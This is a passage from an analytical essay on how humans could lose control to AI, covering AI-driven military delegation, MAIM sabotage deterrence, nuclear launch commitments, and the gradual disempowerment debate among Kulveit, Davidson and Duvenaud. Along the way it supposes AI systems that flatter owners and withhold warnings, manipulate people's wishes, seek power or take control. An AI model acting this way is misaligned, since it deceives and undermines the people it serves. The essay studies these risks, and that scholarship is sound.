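A rapid shift in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose the disputed territory yields 10 a year for ten years. B has an even chance of winning a war now, at a cost of 10, so fighting is worth 40 to it. Next year, A's new AI will cut B's chance to 20 percent. Fighting over the remaining 90 will then be worth only 8 to B, so A will need to offer it barely more than that to settle. Even if A gives B all of the first year's 10, B can expect only about 18 from waiting. B therefore attacks now, although both would have done better with an even split that A could not break. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

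Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a war between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that three causes of war would be especially strong in that case:

- Each side would find it hard to estimate who would win, because a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of victory and no such war has happened before.
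- AI could become more powerful in sudden jumps, which are harder to bargain around than steady growth.
- The two sides would lack focal points, the obvious stopping places that let enemies limit a war without negotiating, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

The first two problems also apply to two states armed with AI. American intelligence can count Chinese ships, but it cannot measure how good China's military AI is, and one successful training run might change the balance within months. Finding focal points is a smaller problem for states, because governments on both sides have cities, borders and civilians, and a long history of recognising the same limits. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, so each has reason to hold back if it expects the other to. "A person decides on nuclear use" could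 work as such a limit, but "appropriate human judgement" is much too vague.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. Both measures would also help rival states avoid conflict. But a cap on AI is a bargain about future power, so the state that expected to gain most from faster growth would have the strongest reason to reject or break it.

### Retaliation, and wars nobody would choose

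A state that can still destroy its attacker after losing every battle has less to fear from slow decisions. As long as its missile submarines survive, their crews do not have to fire within seconds. Retaliation also changes the first-strike condition. Since f − s can never be more than 1, no first-strike advantage can rule out a stable deal once a + b is greater than 1, which means that the two sides' combined losses from war exceed the value of what they are fighting over, as they easily would in a nuclear war.

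A state can deter a rival without equal forces. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Likewise, falling behind in AI is probably not a total loss for a state that can still retaliate, though policymakers seem to think about AI differently and may regard it as one.

Nuclear deterrence depends on an attacker being unable to destroy the retaliatory force. If AI could locate submarines or disable the communications that carry a launch order, an attacker could strike first with less fear of retaliation. The defender might then be tempted to automate its response. New missiles add to this pressure by shortening the time to decide. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify and answer an attack, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons can cut that to under ten. Nuclear weapons are also of little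 use in small disputes. A state that lost an island to a faster drone force might not think it worth a nuclear war.

A simple objection to the state-conflict argument is that it seems to require a world war that could well destroy humanity, and no sane leader would think such a war was a good idea. If leaders will not fight it, they will not have to give up control to win it.

The reply is that the prospect of war is enough to make states delegate to AI. Governments bought missiles throughout the Cold War because they feared a war they were trying to avoid, and they could adopt AI for the same reason. This reply has some force, because states in the bargaining model still have a motive to delegate even when nobody fights. A leader can also refuse a catastrophic war but accept a small risk of one each year, and a 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years.

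But the reply weakens the argument somewhat. In peacetime a government can test its AI, keep it switched off, or wait to see what its rival does. It can also build autonomous forces while people still decide whether to use them. Fear of war better explains why states would buy such forces than why leaders would let AI set the aims of a war they did not want.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

If one state were about to build AI powerful enough to overcome its rivals' defences, ordinary deterrence might stop working. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think rivals would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from a bid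 for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state could escalate its sabotage of a rival, starting with cyberattacks, then corrupting the rival's models, and in extreme cases destroying data centres or the supply of AI chips. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. The paper's outlook on this is fairly hopeful, because states can improve both abilities.

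Critics doubt that states can reliably deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A forbidden training run may be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion because it can look like ordinary work in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the red lines are unclear and the threats may not be credible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. If two governments disagree about where a red line is, one may regard its sabotage as routine enforcement while the other sees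 an unprovoked attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the proposal is circular, because deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard of it. The paper also argues that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what states need to watch.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics by restating the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that stabilising measures can at least make their behaviour more predictable. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that states would be at peace without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an open race would also raise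 the risk of escalation. But Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not answer the problem of red lines, which a government would have to solve before its threats could deter anyone.

Even if MAIM worked, it would do little to keep people involved in military decisions. It applies to a few enormous AI projects, so armies could keep delegating targeting to weaker systems. The threat of sabotage would also give every leading state a reason to defend its data centres at machine speed, and cyber defence is one of the areas where human approval is hardest to keep.

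### Keeping people in nuclear decisions

Nuclear launch is the decision that governments have most clearly promised to leave to humans. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

Neither commitment is strong. Congress can change the law, and no inspector checks whether either country keeps the promise. AI Frontiers argues that the commitments matter less than the character of political leaders, who would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. On this view, Biden and Xi could agree easily because neither would ever have considered doing so. China's rules reserve the launch decision for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also heads the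 Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

States also have little to gain from handing nuclear decisions to AI. An army uses AI to find moving targets and strike them repeatedly, but nuclear planners choose large, mostly fixed targets long in advance. So q − p is small and C is enormous, which makes this the easiest decision for a state to leave to humans. The promise is therefore poor evidence that governments would make a similar one about drones, where they would give up a real advantage.

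Formal authority over a launch also does not guarantee influence over it. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. But a president with six minutes to respond may be unable to form a judgement independent of the AI's assessment. To keep their influence, the president would need separate sources of warning and enough time to compare them, and neither the US law nor the 2024 statement provides these.

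### Agreements between a few powers

Very few states lead in AI, and they will have to deal with each other for decades. That should make cooperation easier, because each can punish the others for cheating. In the two-state game described earlier, a state that delegates alone gains 8 compared with mutual restraint, and each state loses 2 when both delegate. Suppose the two face that choice every year over limited disputes, and either will delegate permanently once it catches the other cheating. A state caught after one year of cheating gains 8 and then loses 2 every year, so its gain is gone after four more years. If its rival takes three years to notice, it gains 24, which takes twelve years of losses to cancel.

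Slow detection is a serious problem for a rule about human approval, because a state can break the rule by changing software. Repeated dealings also encourage restraint only if both sides survive to punish cheating. Fearon compares states that face a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. Expecting to deal with each other again can support restraint in border disputes or air defence, but not if one side expects to win a permanent advantage by cheating once.

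After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

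An unwritten promise to keep humans "involved" forbids very little. A general who approves a campaign plan is involved in every strike that follows, even if AI picks all the targets. The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. One government could use it to explain that a drone attack was a malfunction before the other responds. This would address the information problem without requiring either side to give up a weapon.

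The wider negotiations have moved slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular kinds of arms. At a meeting in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts may recommend a binding treaty, but nobody has committed to one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop".

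About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva mandate for talks a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity.

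Which states support a treaty matters more than how many do. A treaty among 100 states that do not lead in military AI would leave the strongest armies free to delegate to AI, and each of those armies would face the same choice as before. The United States and China could greatly reduce the pressure on each other even if no other state joined them. An agreement between two governments is easier to reach than one among 163, but either government can end it alone.

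Britain is trying a broader forum, the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the countries that matter most, the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot enforce what they agree, and the compact is still only a proposal. Independent checks would be the most valuable part if they covered military systems, though governments are least likely to admit inspectors to those.

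### Why one ban held and another failed

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, and the Second World War tested that ban under the conditions that the state-conflict argument describes. Germany and Britain both kept large stocks of gas but never used it against each other in battle, even when one of them faced invasion or total defeat.

Rules for submarines collapsed in the same war. By 1936 Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany had accepted that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany abandoned the rule in stages from the autumn of 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

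Military value explains much more of the difference than verification does, since a gas attack and a torpedoed ship are both hard to hide. Gas offered little lasting advantage against troops with masks, and each side feared that the other would use it on its own cities. The ban failed where that fear was missing. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not reply in kind. Following the rules for submarines, by contrast, took away most of a submarine's military value, because it had to surface and give up its concealment, and a merchant ship with a gun or a radio could then sink it or call for help.

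The limit on gas was also clearer than the submarine rule. Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leaves states to argue about how much and where. Under the submarine rule, states could dispute whether an armed merchant ship in a convoy still counted as a merchant ship.

A rule requiring human approval of nuclear launches resembles the ban on gas. A state would gain little by breaking it, the consequences could be terrible, and the rule is easy to state. Requiring human approval of each drone strike is closer to the submarine rule, because an army that obeys it can't use its drones when heavy jamming cuts them off from their operators. It is also harder to police than either older rule. Investigators can find gas in the soil or a torpedo hole in a hull, but they can't tell from a wrecked lorry whether a person approved the strike.

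## How control could pass to AI without a war

According to the competence argument, humans could lose control just by delegating work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. A bank might let AI decide who gets a loan, and a finance ministry might let it draft the budget, though neither has a rival that could destroy it. A treaty that kept a person behind every drone strike would not stop them.

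AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) lays out this argument in five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. Where competence matters, most decisions therefore go to AI.
3. AI systems also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
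4. Once AI makes most decisions, humans no longer control the future.
5. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human standards.

An AI can have better judgement than a person, work faster or cost less. Cost may matter most in ordinary business, since a lender will probably still choose an AI that assesses loans slightly worse than a person if it does so at a thousandth of the price.

Step 3 describes AI that acts against its owners' intentions, so it belongs with the better-known argument about misaligned AI. Step 5 is about whether losing control would be bad, not whether it will happen. Without them, the argument rests on steps 1, 2 and 4.

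Step 2 applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, because people have a right to make many decisions even if they make them badly. Citizens can vote without choosing wisely, and patients can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. The step is more convincing for firms, because a firm that decides badly loses customers to one that decides well.

AI Impacts' main objection is to step 4. People don't usually lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. A trading firm's program may make more decisions in a second than its owner makes in a year, and it makes the owner richer. The number of decisions software makes is also a poor measure of control, since a spam filter can make a billion a day without taking a billion decisions away from anyone.

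The owner of the trading program can at least see whether it made money. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult allies and can't tell an honest applicant from one who just interviews well. The analogy gives a good reason to worry about AI whose motives nobody can check. But the child loses the company only by hiring someone disloyal, so the analogy doesn't show how people would lose control to AI that did what they wanted.

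### From AI's gain to humanity's loss

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power: "power-to", the ability to do things, and "power-over", the ability to make others do things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off by definition. But one party can gain power-to without making others worse off. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but the cured patients can do more too. Bales shows that confusing the two kinds can make power seem like a fixed quantity, so that if AI has more of it, humans must have less, which is why step 4 is tempting.

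An AI that makes excellent decisions has gained power-to. To conclude that humans have lost power, the argument needs a further claim about how AI gets this ability or what it does with it. Bales considers whether AI systems might use their abilities to gain power over people, either to exploit their labour or to stop them from interfering. This would require capabilities in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to overpower people but could still benefit from their labour or be hindered by their resistance. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade, which often takes fewer resources and carries less risk, even between unequal countries.

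AI systems might instead take resources that people need, even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to them. One system with unlimited ambitions could do this, or a great many systems with modest ambitions could do it together. Bales also imagines people keeping most of the Earth while AI builds a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might then live well but would have no say in most of what happened.

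In both cases, Bales assumes that AI seeks power for itself and has no concern for human flourishing. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. The competence argument therefore doesn't explain why human power would shrink when AI isn't seeking power. Gradual disempowerment offers an explanation, since people have influence partly because others need them, and AI could end that need.

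### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence simply because the systems run on human work and thought.
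3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can turn money into political influence, and political influence into more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough from what people want, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

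The second claim is the most important. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by providing it, and few of them need to care about the customer. The customer can pay for the coffee because somebody else pays for the customer's work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, workers would by default no longer receive most of the money, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

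Earlier machines also replaced workers, who moved to jobs that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do the new jobs too. The change may be hard to recognise at first. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. *Who's in Charge?* adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A worker who loses a job to such a team has lost it to another person with better tools, as many workers have before.

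Culture depends on people in a similar way. An idea needs people to remember it and pass it on, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail, since many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries. But if AI systems wrote, spread and increasingly read most of what circulated, an ideology could survive despite the harm it did to people.

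### Why states have needed their citizens

Most governments depend heavily on taxes from people's work and spending. That gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive, even if they don't care about people's welfare. AI would weaken that reason by producing most of the income. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that replacing workers may cut the payroll-tax revenue that pays for public services. A government could make up the loss by taxing AI companies, but its budget would then depend more on those companies than on an educated workforce.

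Even totalitarian states also need people to serve as soldiers and police. An army can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, so rulers avoid mistreating the part of the population its soldiers come from. Individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced soldiers and police, rulers would no longer face these risks, provided that the machines obeyed.

Officials and judges have influence because they apply the law, and they often use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd or cruel result. An AI official would not take bribes or build a private power base, which would be a great improvement in many countries, but it would also not resign in protest. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws might become too complex for citizens to use without AI's help.

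Finally, governments rely on most people's consent, because they can't force everyone at once to pay taxes and obey the law. Strikes and protests are effective because they withdraw that consent. A strike matters much less when AI does the work, and a government with AI surveillance may be able to stop a protest before it starts.

Kulveit and colleagues use this dependence to explain part of the history of democracy. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped bring about democracy after two generations. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a coauthor, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that being needed limits how bad life can get.

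Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or fight. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This suggests that people can keep their influence after their labour stops being useful. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and no democracy has had a population made up almost entirely of people the state could do without.

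*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will keep these powers in law, but an election removes a president only if the president's guards obey the winner. If the guards are AI, whether the president leaves depends on whose orders the AI follows, and the sitting president should not be the one to decide that.

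### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need their citizens less than others. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position.

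*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, applies the same comparison to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state has used oil money to give citizens jobs and services but has kept political power from them. So these two countries are better evidence that a government can make people comfortable without giving them influence than that it will let them starve.

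The paper recommends that governments pass the tax soon, before they lose their reasons to look after people. But a government that depends on this tax would have the same problem as one that depends on oil. The tax might still be worthwhile if voters could secure a right to the proceeds while they still had the power to insist on it.

Norway suggests that this is possible. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil money may do more to keep existing rulers in place than to destroy institutions that already work. But every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials. AI could remove those needs too, so Norway is only a partial test.

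### How the pressures reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having one institution correct another, as people usually expect, moves the problem without solving it. If companies replace workers with AI, the government can tax the companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would then depend on it for their food, which would give it power over them. The state would also gain power over citizens if it protected them from manipulative AI content, because it would have to decide what they may see. Giving voters more control over the state would help with that, but it would make the state more vulnerable to whatever AI has done to the voters' opinions.

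Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game, because each one leaves the hard part of the problem for someone else to solve. An economist expects the government to share out the gains, a political scientist expects voters to keep the government honest, and neither has checked whether the other's solution still works when nobody needs human labour. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a single institution. But institutions can also strengthen each other, so the criticism doesn't show that they will all fail. For example, voters who own shares have money to spend on politics and can vote to protect their shares.

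Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that stories of gradual decline include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In these stories, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it years before it could, and the conflict might change the course of AI altogether.

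Duvenaud agrees that people will resist, but he thinks their resistance could provoke governments to take away their freedoms. He says that if 30 or 40 percent of the population had no jobs and plenty of time, a state that let them all protest as effectively as people can today would collapse. Governments have tolerated civil disobedience partly because most people have to go to work. They have also had to let people move freely so they could do their jobs. Without that need, any party in power would face pressure to restrict them.

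Which of them is right may depend on the order in which AI replaces people. If it replaces office workers before the police and the army, millions of people will have a reason to protest while the government still needs humans to stop them. If it replaces the security forces first, protest will be much less effective by the time most people want to use it.

### Why aligned AI might prevent it

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that any of this would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He reasons that if AI replaces all workers, wages disappear, but somebody still owns the data centres, factories and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these human owners, who can have superhuman AI invest it for them.

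Even if AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with enough computing power can run more copies. The AI systems would then have nothing to save. If wages stay higher, governments can take more than half of the income in tax and give that money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason to let AI own anything. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without checking in, keep the profit, and still compete.

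Even if AI produced almost everything that people read and watch, people would still shape culture by choosing what to pay for. Davidson admits that AI could exploit their weaknesses, as some apps already do. But he expects the victims to do visibly badly and lose status, so that others copy people who use AI more sensibly.

His argument about the state is the strongest. Ordinary citizens might well lose their influence when the state no longer needs their work. But it is hard to see how the same process would remove the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies. Davidson estimates that dozens of people control these organisations. They want to keep their power and, if engineers have solved alignment, can ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they are about to lose it. Cooperation would be easier because few people would have to agree on a response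 and they would deal with each other repeatedly. As with agreements between rival armies, slow detection of cheating or the chance of a decisive advantage could still undermine this cooperation.

Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

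Other critics of gradual disempowerment make a stronger version of the point about advisers. Suppose every shareholder, board member and politician has an AI loyal only to them. Before a company changes its rules, each of them can ask their AI whether the change would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so. This requires only ordinary selfishness, not generosity or agreement between rivals. People without their own adviser would be less safe, but for all humans to lose power, every loyal adviser would have to fail or be ignored.

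### Whether leaders could act on the warning

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit answers that companies and governments will build most powerful AI systems and align them to their own interests. An AI that works for the US government could be loyal to the government as an institution, in which case the state could run without any human having real power over it, and its leaders would approve whatever it produced. Or the AI could be loyal to the president personally. That would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and the citizens to fight it.

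Davidson asks why the officials who set up the government's AI would let it override them, and why they wouldn't change its goals when they saw this coming. Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation often serves the institution more than they control it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how the money is spent. Humans could likewise remain the legal owners of the economy while having very little say in it.

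The British monarchy is not a very good example of a peaceful transfer of power. As another commenter points out, Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after trying to rule against Parliament. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those events in mind. If control passed to AI in the same way, the change would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

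Duvenaud's better example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began. The aristocrats could see what was happening but mostly failed to share in the new wealth, so they fell behind without anyone having to take their estates. But that wealth went to other people, the factory owners. For AI to take the factory owners' place, it would have to own or control something itself, and Davidson says people don't need to allow that.

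Ownership may also protect fewer people than he suggests. In another comment on his post, Duvenaud noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. Davidson replied that such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who could invest, not transfer it to AI. Duvenaud also pointed out that a pensioner who loses their pension might starve, unlike someone who loses their savings but can still work. Once nobody can earn a living, a single theft or bad law could ruin people permanently.

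Truthful advice helps only if leaders listen to it and are able to follow it. Duvenaud asks why current leaders so often appoint bad advisers. He also thinks competition will constrain politicians who do understand the danger. He told Wiblin that candidates will promise to keep humans in control, then find once in office that the policies make their country less competitive. Voters will then elect someone else who makes the same promise and faces the same problem. The competitive pressure that drives military delegation also applies to tax rates, labour laws and the speed of government.

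Another of the paper's authors suggests that leaders might give up power knowingly, without AI deceiving anyone. A ruler could accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI would take full control. Anyone who took such a deal would gain an immediate advantage, which would push others to take one too. The same author adds that leaders who want to cooperate may still disagree about how to divide the benefits, because there is often no obviously fair split.

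The reply about culture is harder to assess. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what people want, so they don't enter the market with fixed tastes. He says, for example, that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence political debate in the United States and sway people more than ten million times as rich as the writers. If he is right, money is a weak defence against persuasion. But someone must pay for the persuasion or profit from it, and for now that is always a person. The commenter who brought up Charles I thinks that even if supporters of AI rule produced 99 percent of all content, the remaining 1 percent might be just as engaging, and people could prefer it because it was on their side.

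### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also built the most convincing story he could for the other side. In the first version, AI doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. There are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The most competitive AI systems spend some of their effort on aims that are worthless to humans. People who use these systems get ahead and come to believe that this is fine, or even that AI deserves to inherit the future. People who object use less AI and fall behind.

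This story involves far more leaders than the few dozen in his objection, and they are more divided. Their countries can't easily make a deal because each side's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code to check that it will keep its promises, and neither side will allow that. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives its owner a tiny benefit and spends over 99 percent of the resources on its own aims. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that culture would change so much, partly because people with very long lives would keep their old values.

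In the second version, engineers have solved alignment, but companies don't sell aligned AI. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and supports their political side, and governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. Companies that sell flattering AI don't want to admit it, even internally, so their own executives lose access to honest advice. When disaster approaches, no AI warns anyone in power. A minority may insist on truthful AI, but they own less than 1 percent of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

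Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to things they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest model for themselves, and a company could keep one for internal use. These are good reasons to think somebody would get the warning, but they don't show that this person could persuade anyone else.

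### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. An AI that flatters customers because flattery sells is aligned in this sense. Kulveit agrees that solving alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson's standard is between these two, and requires AI to be truthful and represent its user's interests. The disagreement isn't only about the word, though, because even when Davidson adopts Kulveit's weaker standard, he is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

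People who fear gradual disempowerment and their critics also disagree about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep humans in control. Suppose two groups are equally powerful. Group A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Those who fear disempowerment expect A to win because B has accepted a constraint that A hasn't. Critics reply that B's AI can do everything A's AI does and let its humans decide only how to use what it gains. They add that keeping the humans alive in the meantime would take very few resources.

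The outcome depends on whether staying in control sets B back once or every year. If B loses a fifth of its resources once, its share of the total falls from 50 percent to 44 percent and stays there. If B instead falls 2 percent further behind A every year, its share drops to about 12 percent after a century and less than 2 percent after two. A one-time loss is plausible if B can check its AI thoroughly at the start and then trust it. The losses continue if people have to keep reviewing decisions, or if every new generation of AI needs checking again. A law that bound both groups could remove B's disadvantage, but only if A obeyed it.

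Neither side has shown which kind of cost is more realistic. Davidson has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether people at the very top would lose power to AI that was loyal to them, because nobody has described in convincing detail how that would happen. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small share of the wealth forever. He puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but he counts as doom any future that destroys almost everything he values, including a quick takeover by misaligned AI. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some influence and then fail to align AI.

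The two sides are much closer on what could happen to ordinary citizens. Davidson largely accepts that citizens could lose their influence once the state no longer needs them, and sees this as a route to extreme power concentration. But he thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the process better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Duvenaud wants better institutions and forecasting before people lose the power to demand them. His case for starting early is stronger for citizens than for leaders. A president may be able to change course late, but citizens who wait until machines staff the army will have lost one of their main ways to put pressure on a government.

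## Whether people would still govern themselves under perfectly aligned AI

Most of the argument so far has depended on rivalry between states and competition between firms. Suppose both ended and AI did exactly what people wanted. If people would still lose something important, neither treaties nor better engineering could prevent the loss. Premise 4 of the state-conflict argument, that alignment does not prevent disempowerment, would hold even under the best conditions.

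In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, an AI makes every public decision, such as setting the budget, approving buildings and choosing which roads to repair. It always decides as the residents would have wished. They can overrule any decision by majority vote, but in thirty years they never have. Whether the residents still have autonomy, meaning that they govern themselves, depends on what self-government requires.

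### Getting what one wants

If autonomy means getting what one wants, the residents are fully autonomous. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held a similar view, that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) repeats an objection from Isaiah Berlin that he considers devastating to Hobbes's view of freedom. Hobbes's view implies that a prisoner who wants to leave can become free by learning to enjoy prison life, although every door is still locked. The town's AI could do something similar. Suppose the residents want a hospital, and over five years the AI persuades them that the clinic in the next town is good enough. It then builds nothing, which is what they now want. On this view, they are exactly as autonomous as if they had got their hospital, because they get what they want either way.

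### Being able to change the outcome

The residents are better off than the prisoner because they can vote, but how much an unused vote is worth depends on why nobody uses it. The residents may agree with every decision, or they may no longer be able to recognise a bad one, like the overseers who approve whatever an AI proposes. The town could find out which by asking the AI to slip in one plan a year that most residents would hate, such as closing the library, and seeing whether anyone objects.

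The residents also influence the AI without voting. If they came to prefer a swimming pool to a new library, the AI would build the pool. Their wishes therefore affect the outcome more reliably than under an elected council, which might ignore them or run out of money. If control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, as Chin and colleagues define it, the residents have more of it than their grandparents did. They would keep this influence even if someone abolished the vote, provided the AI stayed aligned. Anyone who still thinks something is missing must believe that the residents should make the decisions themselves or be able to enforce their wishes.

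### Using one's own judgement

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, with one's own motivations and without external control. Krook adds the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that autonomous people act on the desires they want to have. A smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes but lights one anyway is not acting autonomously in this sense.

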